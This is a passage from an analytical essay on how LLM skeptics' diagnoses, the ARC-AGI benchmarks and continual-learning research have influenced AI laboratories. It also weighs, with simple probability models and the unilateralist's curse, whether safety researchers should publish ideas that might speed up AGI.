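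Chollet largely conceded the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as objecting to software made specially for the benchmark but accepting general settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that every customer can use. He also said ARC Prize and OpenAI had repeatedly discussed how best to test OpenAI's models. But if the settings weren't developed for ARC, the improvement they produced can't be evidence that ARC changed what OpenAI built.

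The laboratories seem to care about ARC scores. The Decoder says they are "tuning their systems" to the benchmark's particular logic, and a company that publishes an article about its result on a puzzle game evidently thinks customers or researchers will notice. This redirection is probably small. A team may spend some weeks on training data that resembles ARC without changing the company's main plan. As their ARC scores rose, the models also improved at programming and mathematics, which suggests that most of the gain on ARC came from work the companies would have done anyway.

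### A diagnosis, a target and a prize

Chollet's influence on entrants could have come from his argument, the puzzles, the prize money or the attention. Because these arrived at different times, their effects are a little easier to separate.

Chollet's argument and puzzles were both public from 2019, and scores rose slowly for the next four years. Within months of the million-dollar prize's launch, the best open system had reached 53.5 percent. The prize seems mostly to have spread a promising method, test-time training, and led more people to refine it. Cole and Osman had already shown the method in 2023, in a much less prominent contest, and the open language models that entrants started from had also improved a great deal by 2024.

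The rule about releasing code helped teams refine each other's work. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* says that candidates who don't publish their solutions are removed from prize consideration. The NVIDIA team could therefore start from the ARChitects' work, and Case and Danger later combined their own program with the NVIDIA team's. This saved each group months of repeating what others had done. Research papers are supposed to make this possible too, but they often leave out details that a winning entry must include in order to run.

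Large laboratories took an interest in the benchmark because it gives them a score that journalists and rival companies will recognise. The prize money can't explain their interest, since they don't need it and would have to publish their code to win it. People who reject Chollet's theory of intelligence can still want a high score.

A benchmark can therefore influence research more widely than the diagnosis behind it, but it gives the critic less control over the direction. Developers can dispute or ignore the claim that "LLMs can't adapt to new tasks", but a public score of 0.37 percent is embarrassing whatever they believe. They can raise it by making the model better at learning or by generating millions of practice puzzles, and the puzzles may be enough for some developers.

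Critics have raised this problem with ARC itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) returns to the original puzzles because high scores on them don't prove that a model has learned the rule. A model that understood the falling squares, for example, should also apply the same rule correctly to several new grids, which would be stronger evidence than one right answer.

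### Whether the winners used his method

Chollet was right that larger LLMs alone wouldn't do well on ARC. He was also right, at least in a broad sense, that systems would need to adapt to each puzzle. Nearly every system that has scored well either retrains its network for each puzzle, as the contest entrants did, or uses much of its computing power to work on the particular problem it is given, as reasoning models like o3 do.

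Chollet was less accurate about the mechanism. In 2024 and 2025, the leading entrants mostly had a network produce the answer directly, without writing a program for the rule. Program search worked best when added to a network. Case and Danger's symbolic system scored 13.33 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. When they combined it with the NVIDIA team's network, the combined system scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard, compared with the network's 24.03 percent in 2025. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* reports a smaller test in which an LLM solved 2 of 60 puzzles and an evolutionary search, starting from the LLM's programs, solved 4 more.

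Programs have played a larger part in ARC-AGI-3. Halfway through the 2026 contest, ARC Prize gave first place to The Duck, an entry in which a small LLM plays by writing and running Python code, checking the result and trying again. Its team, Tufa Labs, went on to win with 72.56 percent. The Duck's method is fairly close to what Chollet and Knoop proposed in 2024, with an LLM supplying the intuition and Python as the language for the programs. Ordinary coding assistants, which companies built to sell to programmers, also work this way.

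ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* contains the most interesting evidence for Chollet's view. The organisers noticed that Astra described the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them and planning its moves. The benchmark's software supplied neither a language for such rules nor a search procedure. If the description is accurate, an LLM trained by reinforcement learning arrived at something like the programs Chollet said it needed. He could take this as confirmation that intelligence requires programs, but he had also expected LLMs to need a different kind of system to find them, and Astra seems to have found them on its own.

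Chollet's defence is that passing ARC was never supposed to prove that a system is AGI. ARC Prize describes the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and people, and says it needs new versions as the technology improves. That is a reasonable way to run a benchmark, though it makes his broader claim about LLMs difficult to refute. The gap in 2019 was in working out a new rule from a few examples, and by early 2026 it was in exploring an unfamiliar game without instructions. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is preparing a fourth version for early 2027, aimed at an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas.

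## Continual learning: how a long-known gap became a goal of the laboratories

When GPT-6 Astra finishes an unfamiliar ARC game, its network's weights are the same as when it started. It may have worked out the rules, but this won't help it with a similar game next week unless somebody saves its notes or OpenAI uses the game to train a later model. People, by contrast, keep learning as they work. AI researchers call this ability continual learning. Critics of LLMs and many of the people who build them say the models lack it. Even Byrnes, who withholds most of his diagnosis, has published an argument about it.

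### Learning task B and forgetting task A

The main obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting. A network that learns task A and then task B does much worse when retested on A. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, in an early paper on neural networks. *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes a way for LLMs to learn from feedback while people use them, traces the problem to their paper.

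A made-up network with two weights shows how it happens. The network estimates the price of a café order by multiplying the number of coffees by one weight and the number of cakes by the other, then adding the results. Both weights start at 0. In task A, it learns that a coffee and a cake together cost £10. This example doesn't show which item costs more, so training raises both weights equally, to 5. In task B, it learns that a coffee alone costs £1. Training lowers the coffee weight to 1 but doesn't change the cake weight, because the order included no cake.

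| Stage | Coffee weight | Cake weight | Estimate for coffee and cake (correct: £10) | Estimate for coffee (correct: £1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | £0 | £0 |
| After task A | 5 | 5 | £10 | £5 |
| After task B | 1 | 5 | £6 | £1 |

Weights of 1 and 9 would have fitted both tasks. But training on task B did not penalise the network for getting task A wrong, and both tasks depended on the coffee weight. Large networks also share many of their weights between tasks.

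*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the standard remedies into four families. One of them, replay, mixes old examples with the new ones. If the café network then alternates between the first order and the second, its error on task A falls from £4 to £2 to £1. Another family changes the weights only in ways that leave the old answers unchanged. For example, lowering the coffee weight by 4 and raising the cake weight by 4 keeps the first order at £10 and gives the right price for coffee.

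Of the other two families, one protects the weights that mattered for earlier tasks and the other gives each new task its own weights. Protecting weights can prevent new learning. A café network that can't change its coffee weight, for example, will never learn the price of coffee. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity, and every remedy has to balance the two.

LLMs forget too. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which further training on instructions made models worse at reasoning, reading comprehension and specialist knowledge. The larger models forgot more, though the largest had only 7 billion weights, small by current standards. In other experiments, training on a series of new tasks weakened the models' safety training. Some of this loss may be superficial, because one group found that a model could still have the old knowledge but no longer apply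 it properly. Freezing the lower layers of the network largely prevented this.

Developers can already limit forgetting when they have the old data and plenty of computing power. Hou and colleagues report that models with up to 10 billion weights absorbed large new collections of text with almost no loss when researchers adjusted the speed of training and replayed a little of the old text. Learning from each conversation as it happens is much harder. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), companies update their deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, rather than after each conversation.

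### Notes in the context

An LLM's context is the text it can use when it answers. If someone tells the model that their company files invoices by customer instead of date, it can follow this rule for the rest of the conversation. Its weights don't change, so a new conversation starts without the rule. Many chatbots now get around this by saving notes and adding them to the context of later conversations.

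Notes work well for a filing rule but less well for a skill. Nobody learns the violin by reading a good player's notes, however complete. An LLM that has spent a month fixing a company's software could record that the database freezes when two reports run at the same time, but it would struggle to write down whatever helps an experienced engineer guess where the next fault will be. At 2,000 words a day, the notes would also reach 500,000 words after 250 working days, and the system would have to reread them all or find the relevant ones.

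For a system to keep learning, changes to its weights also have to last. The ARC contestants who used test-time training changed their network's weights separately for each puzzle, so the network didn't build up experience from one puzzle to the next, as a person would. Hou and colleagues likewise point out that extra computation can improve one answer but usually leaves the system unchanged.

They count saved memories and reusable skills stored outside the network as continual learning. By that definition, LLM products already do some of it. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, disagrees. When an interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* suggests that chatbots learn by storing memories about her, he answers, "Their weights never change." But in a footnote to a 2025 essay, he and David Silver accept adaptation "by any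 means", including in the context. The broader definition is reasonable for judging whether a system is useful, since a forgetful person with a good notebook can do many jobs. But it also lets people easily announce that the gap has closed while LLMs still can't pick up a new skill at work.

### Sutton and the insiders

Sutton thinks all learning is continual, so he finds the phrase "continual learning" odd and calls the field weird. His main argument is the "big world hypothesis", which his former student Khurram Javed wrote up as a paper. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complicated than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep adjusting it to whichever part of the world it is in.

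The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train their systems mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to correct the simulation whenever they find that it differs from the road. He is right that people are then doing the learning for the car. But this evidently works, at least for a company that can afford the engineers, so a product can be valuable without learning continually.

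Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, brought this argument to people building LLMs. Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and had worked on AlphaGo. Silver and Sutton wrote that LLMs mostly handle short episodes, such as answering a question, and carry little or nothing over to the next one. They wanted agents to have long "streams" of experience. A health assistant, for example, might follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and adapt its advice to what had worked. It would learn from measurements such as resting heart rate, whereas LLM developers often rely on people to judge an answer before anyone has tried it.

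Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) presents Sutton's first large public talk after winning the Turing Award, in which he made the same case. In the essay, Silver and Sutton thought that current technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation, and that the change was imminent. They described the kind of agent they wanted and sketched how it might choose its rewards, but did not give instructions for building it.

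Two well-known former OpenAI researchers made related points in interviews in late 2025. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, and stressed that people rely on continual learning. Andrej Karpathy complained that you can't just tell an AI agent something and expect it to remember. Both had helped build the technology they were criticising, so LLM developers could hardly dismiss them as outsiders. Sutskever also had his own company, Safe Superintelligence, which had raised billions of dollars.

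Sutton and Javed have since founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. They want a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain. According to Sequoia Capital's summary, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This algorithm keeps resetting a few units that the network hardly uses. Sutton and his colleagues designed it mainly for the opposite problem, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new after long training. Resetting units helps with that but doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. Sutton's confidence is hard to assess until Oak Lab shows a large system that can keep learning without forgetting what it has learned.

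### What the laboratories did

The laboratories worked on forgetting long before they talked much about continual learning. In 2017, DeepMind researchers published elastic weight consolidation, one of the best-known methods for protecting important weights. OpenAI encountered forgetting with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it described in 2022. Training the model to give answers people preferred made it worse at some other tasks. As Hou and colleagues recount, OpenAI reduced the damage by mixing some of the original training back in, a form of replay.

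By 2025, some researchers at the large companies were presenting continual learning as a goal in itself. That November, Google researchers published a design called Nested Learning, in which some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly, so that new information needn't immediately overwrite old knowledge. They reported that an experimental model beat standard transformers of similar size on tests of language and reasoning. But the model was small, and the tests didn't show it learning a job over several months, the kind of learning Silver and Sutton meant.

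Some progress on continual learning came from reinforcement learning, which LLM developers took up largely to improve reasoning. Hou and colleagues report that it also causes less forgetting than training on examples from elsewhere. The model learns from its own attempts, which tends to change its behaviour less than copying somebody else's answers, and the difference can be large.

These methods let companies update their models more often and with less damage, but they don't yet produce a model that learns safely from every customer. *CLaaS* describes one way to attempt this, in which the model keeps retraining on experiences gathered during use. A company that deployed such a system would have to prevent malicious users from teaching it bad habits and keep one customer's secrets from reaching another. It would also have to repeat its safety tests as the model changed. Notes are much easier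 to inspect and delete than changes to the weights, so a cautious company might prefer notes even if it knew how to update the weights.

### Why they became interested

The laboratories' own difficulties best explain their interest in continual learning. OpenAI had to deal with forgetting to finish InstructGPT, regardless of what anyone outside the company was saying. Customers can also see that an assistant repeats a mistake they corrected the day before, which is a reason to fix the problem that doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence.

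Competition probably made continual learning more urgent. If an assistant had spent a year learning how a business works, the business would be reluctant to replace it with a rival's. That gives every developer a reason to offer lasting memory first. Competition would also explain why companies might say little about their methods, which makes it harder to trace which of their ideas came from other people.

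The insiders may have helped make continual learning a respectable priority. Silver could argue for it inside Google DeepMind, and a laboratory's managers would take Sutskever or Karpathy more seriously than most critics. But the insiders had seen the same failures as everyone else at the laboratories, so their statements could just as easily be a result of growing interest as a cause of it.

The three open critics have the weakest claim to credit for making continual learning a goal. LeCun argued for world models and Marcus for symbols. Chollet defined intelligence in terms of learning new skills, but he tested it with short puzzles and games that don't require a system to remember anything for months. Sutton has a better claim, since he had argued for learning from experience for decades and trained some of the people who brought that approach into the laboratories, including Silver. His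 influence came at least as much through his students and algorithms as through his criticism of LLMs.

### What researchers believed and what investors paid for

The 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent doubted that scaling would yield AGI, had 475 respondents. About 20 percent were students, two-thirds worked mainly in universities, and 19 percent worked in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). Many people have nonetheless cited the survey as the view of AI experts.

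The 76 percent may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. About 55 percent chose reasoning and 31 percent chose embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body. If the share for AGI was in that range, about 110 to 200 people gave the pessimistic answers, and all of them would have cared enough about AGI to choose it.

The respondents were probably also more sympathetic to symbolic AI than the staff of an LLM company would be. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 percent thought that at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning would need to be symbolic. A respondent who thought an LLM would need continual learning, but that researchers could add it within a few years, might well have answered "unlikely" to a question about "current approaches".

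Fortune (2025) contrasted the survey with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies were spending on computing hardware and the energy to run it. Executives' predictions of early AGI helped to justify this spending. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who contributed to the AAAI report, thought the money was misplaced because it came without a comparable effort to understand the systems. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* quotes his objection.

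The investors did not necessarily disagree with the researchers. A company can make a lot of money from LLMs that write software and answer customers' questions, even if they never become AGI. Most of the hardware could also be used to train whatever systems come next. Investors might accept the 76 percent figure and still pay for scaling, because the remaining chance of AGI would be worth so much to them.

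The contrast shows that a diagnosis can be popular among researchers yet have little effect on spending. Most respondents worked in universities, which couldn't have built a competing system on that scale. Most skeptics who could fund an alternative had to raise the money themselves, as LeCun did for AMI Labs.

### Did OpenAI delay AGI?

In 2024, Chollet claimed that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years, and he blamed the company's secrecy and the rush into LLMs. That much delay can't already have happened by then, because ChatGPT had been public for less than two years and GPT-3 for about four. Even if all useful work had stopped for two years, AGI would come only roughly two years later. Chollet must have expected the field to stay with LLMs for several more years, or thought that secrecy had done damage that would take a long time to repair. By the end of 2026, ChatGPT had been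 out for about four years, which is still less than the delay he claimed.

Progress on Chollet's own test also casts some doubt on the claim. GPT-4o solved about 5 percent of the original ARC puzzles, and o3's breakthrough came within months of his remark. Chollet guessed that o3 used an LLM to guide a search through possible chains of reasoning. This is close to the approach he had recommended, except that the chains were in ordinary language rather than executable code. If he was right, OpenAI had reached something like his method by working on LLMs.

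His complaint about secrecy has held up better, since Chollet had to guess how o3 worked. But the general method didn't stay private for long. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it had trained its own, which other developers could then build on.

Continual learning is a doubtful example for Chollet, because the popularity of LLMs can't explain why catastrophic forgetting had been a known problem for 33 years when ChatGPT appeared and nobody had fully solved it. Silver and Sutton do agree with him that the field lost something when it turned to LLMs. In their account, researchers largely abandoned systems that discover things for themselves, as AlphaZero had done in chess, because systems trained on human text could do so many more things.

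LLMs also brought money, computing power and talented people into AI, and some of those people now work on alternatives to LLMs. AMI Labs probably could not have raised a billion dollars in 2019. OpenAI may well have delayed a few neglected lines of research, but there is little reason to believe it delayed AGI by five years, and it could easily have brought AGI closer.

### How long a new method might take

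In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that AGI need not be far off even if LLMs can't become AGI. He asks how different the new method has to be. LeCun, for example, would keep deep learning and replace only the LLM, so the field would have to go back to about where it was in 2017, when the transformer appeared. A more radical critic might want something as new as modern deep learning was in 2010, the date Alexander gives for its start.

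He then estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. It might come much sooner, and he puts the chance of its arriving within three years at 25 percent. His figures match a simple formula. If the last such advance came t years ago, the chance of still waiting after another s years is

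t ÷ (t + s).

With t = 9 and s = 3, the chance that the advance has not yet arrived is 9 ÷ 12, or 75 percent, so the chance that it has is 25 percent. For an advance as large as deep learning, t is 16, and the chance of arrival reaches 25 percent after a little over five years. Alexander points out that people who expect LLMs to become AGI also think it will take about three to five years.

The answer depends heavily on the date from which the wait is counted. Alexander measures the time between major advances of any kind. If AGI specifically requires a cure for catastrophic forgetting, one could argue that researchers have been waiting since 1989. Then t is 37, and the chance of a cure doesn't reach 25 percent for another twelve years. That is probably too pessimistic, because far more people are working on the problem now, and they have already found partial remedies. But it shows that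 Lindy's Law isn't much use for predicting when a particular gap will close unless people agree on what kind of advance would close it.

Alexander also expects laboratories to adopt a new method quickly once they need one. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time went into scaling up, and the data centres for that now exist. As long as LLMs keep improving with scale, he doesn't expect the leading laboratories to risk much on anything else. If improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have.

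The laboratories' work on continual learning partly fits this prediction. They have taken up notes, replay and reinforcement learning, which they can add to an LLM without starting again. If one more such addition is enough, they could put it into an existing model very quickly. It would take longer if Sutton is right that a mind has to build most of its knowledge from its own experience. A larger data centre can run more agents at once, but it still takes months to find out whether a health assistant's advice worked.

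## What one more published diagnosis adds

Sutton, LeCun and Marcus have publicly argued for years that LLMs stop learning after training, lack a world model or need help from explicit symbols, and they reach far larger audiences than most safety researchers do. A safety researcher who privately believes something similar might wonder whether keeping quiet achieves anything.

Readers argued about this in the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post suggesting that people rethink their focus on AI doom if little has changed by 2028. One commenter, whose job depends on evaluating LLMs accurately, wrote that a single clever insight would close at least half the remaining distance to AGI. The commenter had candidates in mind and wouldn't argue for them, but said that several research groups, including at least one leading laboratory, were already working hard on the idea.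 Another reader asked how a LessWrong comment could make any difference if those groups were already working on it.

### A rough estimate of the speed-up

One way to answer is to multiply four numbers:

expected speed-up = chance the diagnosis is right × chance it adds something not already public × chance that capable people act on it × months saved if they do.

Each chance applies only if the earlier conditions hold. The table shows these chances for two made-up cases: a safety researcher restates a familiar complaint, or publishes an original, specific idea that people notice.

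| | Restatement | Original, specific idea |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it is right | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance it adds something new | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chance capable people act on it | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Months saved if they do | 12 | 12 |
| Expected speed-up | 0.012 months (about 9 hours) | 0.58 months (about 17 days) |

Nobody has measured any of these inputs, so neither result is very reliable, but comparing them is more useful. The second result is 48 times the first because novelty contributes a factor of 8 and attention a factor of 6, while the other two rows are the same in both cases. Someone deciding whether to publish should therefore think hard about what is already public and who is likely to read the piece. Raising the chance of being right from 0.2 to 0.4 would double both results and leave their ratio unchanged.

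The 17 days is also an average of very uneven outcomes. The three chances in the second case multiply to 0.048, so publishing has about a 95 percent chance of changing nothing and a 5 percent chance of making AGI come a year sooner. For the restatement, the chance that AGI comes a year sooner is one in a thousand.

The formula leaves out the effect of a wrong diagnosis, and in these cases a diagnosis is four times as likely to be wrong as right. Suppose a wrong but original idea wastes a month of the field's time whenever people act on it. That would delay AGI by 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.19 months on average, which reduces the expected speed-up from 17 days to about 12. A person who fears AGI could count this delay in favour of publishing.

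### The case that the hazard is small

Biologists have thought about information hazards for longer than AI researchers have, and some use a test much like the formula's second term. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) calls information high risk only if it adds a significant capacity for harm "over what is already widely available". Most complaints about LLMs would not meet that standard. Laboratories were working on catastrophic forgetting, for example, years before anyone called it the main obstacle to AGI, and they have many more people working on it than the critics do.

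One more published diagnosis may also save almost no time. In the earlier example with ten teams and ten candidates, a critic who named the right ingredient spared the teams some wasted tests but didn't make the finished system arrive any sooner. The commenter who wouldn't share their candidates had guessed a year earlier that AGI was four or five breakthroughs away. Reasoning models, which the commenter counts as one of those breakthroughs, then arrived without the commenter having to tell anyone what was missing.

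Someone at a laboratory would also have to notice the idea among thousands of others, believe it, and persuade a manager to give it computing time. LeCun couldn't change Meta's main plan from inside the company, so a little-known author on a forum is unlikely to change OpenAI's. The 0.3 in the second case seems high for most forum posts.

A published idea is also rarely both new to a laboratory and likely to get its attention. Laboratories are most likely to act on ideas that are easy to test and fit their existing systems, but those are also the ideas their own staff are most likely to have had already. A very unusual idea is more likely to be new to them, but it is also easier to dismiss.

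### How it could still add something

Publishing is more hazardous if the safety researcher has a specific method as well as a diagnosis. The diagnosis that neural networks forget old tasks has been public since 1989. Replaying some old examples while training on new ones is a method that a programmer can try the same afternoon. If a skeptic is withholding a method like that for an unsolved problem, the fact that famous critics already state the diagnosis is no reason to publish the method.

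Spelling out a known principle can add to the hazard even when experts learn nothing from it. In 2018 a team published how it had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially ordered pieces of DNA. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) points out that this hardly surprised specialists, who had already seen far larger genomes assembled. But most people would not have connected synthetic yeast chromosomes with dangerous viruses, and the news coverage made that connection for them. AI laboratories such as OpenAI employ specialists, so the comparison applies better to outsiders who might build something.

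The hazard also depends on how much else is already known. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which one piece is less hazardous if many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. Byrnes thinks AGI is missing one very hard piece. In a discussion of *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a box in a basement* (2025), he predicts that once people understand in outline how the brain figures things out, some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them fill in the details quickly. If he's right, an outline would be enough to do harm. If intelligence needs twenty separate inventions, as some of his readers suspect, publishing one of them matters much less.

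Agreement between critics is also evidence. Suppose a laboratory sees a 10 percent chance that a certain ingredient is what LLMs lack, and that an informed critic is three times as likely to name that ingredient if it is the right answer as if it is not. After one critic names it, the laboratory should raise its estimate to 25 percent. A second critic brings the estimate to 50 percent and a third to 75. These figures hold only if the critics reach their views independently, and someone who has read LeCun for ten years can't do that completely. But a safety researcher may be more convincing than LeCun if they would rather AGI came later and have no start-up to promote.

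The public critics also disagree about what is missing. A laboratory familiar with the proposals of Marcus, LeCun, Chollet and Sutton would still have to choose among them, so a persuasive argument for one would add something, even though all four are already public. How much it adds depends on what the proposals cost to try. A rich company can run small experiments on all four at once, but it may be able to afford only one full-sized attempt.

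The formula measures only when AGI arrives, not how many people can build it. The commenter under *Consider chilling out in 2028* saw a large difference between a couple of laboratories reaching AGI internally and everyone on the internet being able to do it with a freely available model. Publishing an idea helps a few giant companies if each further improvement in LLMs requires ten times as much money, but it helps nearly everyone if the missing abilities resemble reasoning, which the commenter thought a university group could add to an existing model for less than $5,000 of computing.

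Lewis and colleagues make the same distinction in biology. Sharing an easily discovered fact does little harm when the only likely misusers are a few highly capable groups, because they probably know it already. But if there are many less capable misusers, most of them may be unable to discover it alone. So "the laboratories already know" is a good answer to someone who fears the laboratories, but a weak one to Byrnes, who expects AGI to run on ordinary hardware.

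Even restatements might add up. Esvelt says each citation of a public hazard seems nearly harmless but contributes to a tragedy of the commons, and he deliberately left the citations out of his own paragraph on the subject. Multiplying nine hours by a hundred restatements gives more than five weeks, which is too high because each restatement leaves less for the next one to add.

### Whether someone else would find it anyway

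One reader of *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* says that in 2015 he foresaw the flexible routing of information that transformers supplied two years later. If he remembers correctly, an outsider and a group of engineers reached the same idea independently, so keeping his version secret would not have delayed anything.

Byrnes doubts that ideas generally turn up as soon as people look for them. In the same discussion, he asked why nobody had published belief propagation, a method of calculating probabilities across a network of connected facts, until Judea Pearl did in 1982. A reader replied that it would have been hard to test, and of little use, before computers. Byrnes answered that a 1960s mainframe could have run it. He compared it with the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of finding which frequencies make up a signal. Gauss had the basic idea in 1805, and other people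 had the gist of it in 1932 and 1942, but the modern version dates from 1965.

The history of the Fourier transform supports both sides. Several people found it independently, so one mathematician's silence would hardly have mattered. Yet the modern version came 160 years after Gauss's, so a rediscovery can come very late. In *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes also lists wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin as things people could have invented years earlier. He concedes that such delays are rather rare when an invention could be extremely profitable, as AGI obviously could.

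The number of people looking probably matters more than these anecdotes. If one group has a 2 percent chance of finding a missing ingredient in any month, the average wait is 50 months. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, and the average wait falls to five and a half months. A skeptic who publishes the ingredient can't save the field more time than that on average. The 12 months in the table would be too high for a fashionable problem, and perhaps much too low for one that everyone ignores.

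Another reader of Byrnes's 2023 post expected an automated process to find the missing changes by trying millions of ideas and going through all published papers and open-source code. Such a process would rediscover ideas sooner. It would also read even obscure skeptics' published work, which would weaken the argument that nobody pays attention to little-known people.

A short wait still doesn't make the hazard zero. The commenter who left their candidates unstated said that if they had to die of cancer in either six months or twelve, they would choose twelve.

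### What silence costs

In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. They got permission to publish without releasing the gene sequence, since a malicious reader might have used it to make the toxin. Lewis and colleagues explain that withholding it also severely limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. The secrecy helped to preserve a mistake about how dangerous the toxin was. When the researchers eventually shared the bacteria that produced it, other laboratories contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

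A withheld diagnosis of LLMs can go wrong the same way. Its author thinks it is dangerous because they think it is right, and the people who might show them that it is wrong never see it. One reader of the LessWrong exchange objected to a habit there of mentioning frightening ideas without stating them, writing, "If you explained the idea, we could shoot it down!" The original poster complained that he couldn't tell an honest report of a complicated theory from an idea that spreads because it is frightening, so he filed it under "Well, maybe" and mostly ignored it.

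The commenter's answer to that was "Good." They wanted to be credible enough to make a few people stop doing risky research, but not so credible that anyone would try the idea. It's hard to see how a hint could do both, since people who doubt it will carry on as before and those who believe it will know there is something to look for. There are precedents in biological weapons. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan took the Geneva protocols' ban on them as a sign that Western powers thought they were useful, and American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

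Silence also makes it hard to judge a forecast. Another reader asked the commenter to name a date by which the prediction would count as wrong, which was a reasonable request because a date would reveal almost nothing about the mechanism. The commenter had written down specific predictions, but kept them private and used them only to stay honest. They could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text, which would let them prove later that they hadn't changed a word. That would be better evidence than a memory of having been right in 2015, though it wouldn't let anyone criticise the idea in the meantime, and a dishonest forecaster could publish hashes of ten predictions and reveal only the best one.

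Safety researchers may also prepare for the wrong kind of AI. This could be the largest downside of publishing, but like the hazard, it depends on the uncertain probability that the diagnosis is right. Suppose publishing a diagnosis would persuade 20 people to spend five years each on the safety of whatever comes after LLMs. If the diagnosis has a 20 percent chance of being right, those 100 person-years have an 80 percent chance of going to the wrong problem. The move is worthwhile only if a person-year on the successor, when the diagnosis is right, does more than four times as much good as a person-year on LLMs when it is wrong. It could, because so few people work on the successor now. But a skeptic who discounts the hazard of publishing because they are probably wrong must discount the benefit for the same reason.

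### When the most optimistic person decides

Several people may be withholding the same idea, and any one of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this leads to ideas being released too often, even if everyone means well.

Let V be the true value of publishing, which is negative if publishing does more harm than good. Each person estimates V with some random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x. The chance p that a given person wrongly publishes a harmful idea, and the chance P that at least one of N people does, are

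p = 1 − F(−V)

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16 percent chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50 percent in a group of four and 82 percent in a group of ten. This happens even when nobody is biased or selfish, because the decision falls to whoever makes the largest error in favour of publishing. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb, whose mechanism only four governments were thought to know until staff at the Progressive magazine worked it out and printed it.

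By the same arithmetic, one person's restraint may achieve little. If ten people have the idea, a skeptic who keeps quiet makes a difference only if the other nine do too, and the chance of that is 0.84⁹, or about 21 percent. The curse is still a reason for caution, even though someone else will probably publish the idea anyway.

A careful person could allow for the curse by publishing only if the benefits look well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far above in a version of the model where the true values of ideas vary as much as people's errors do. If two people hold the idea, each should publish only when their estimate is at least 0.54 typical errors above zero, and if four people hold it, the threshold rises to one typical error. People who withhold ideas rarely know how many others have them, so they would have to guess the threshold.

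When any one person can block an initiative, the curse works in reverse and too little happens. MIRI's private meetings worked this way, because the whole group had to agree before anyone released what was said. If releasing an idea would do as much good as the idea above would do harm, and five members judge it independently, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one wrongly objects.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest imagining a vote among everyone able to act, and acting only if a majority would approve. For diagnoses of LLMs, the result depends on who gets a vote. LeCun, Marcus and Chollet would presumably vote to publish, and the skeptics who withhold their diagnoses would vote against, but nobody knows how many such skeptics there are. Bostrom and colleagues also recognise that some people can't act only because they thought the idea was bad and stopped developing it. A vote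 among people with finished ideas would therefore exclude the researcher who told MIRI's readers about dropping any line of inquiry that seems likely to increase risk.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, lists people who did a great deal of good by acting against the judgement of those around them, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It argues that dissenters already face punishment, lost funding and their own wish to fit in, so they don't need another reason to hold back. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded that their principle might have done badly in the past, but they think the pressure against acting alone is now weak in science, which gives honours and prizes for being first. That pressure is weak in AI research, where publication brings citations and recruits, but it is probably stronger on LessWrong, where a reader congratulated Byrnes for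 "not leaking scary info".

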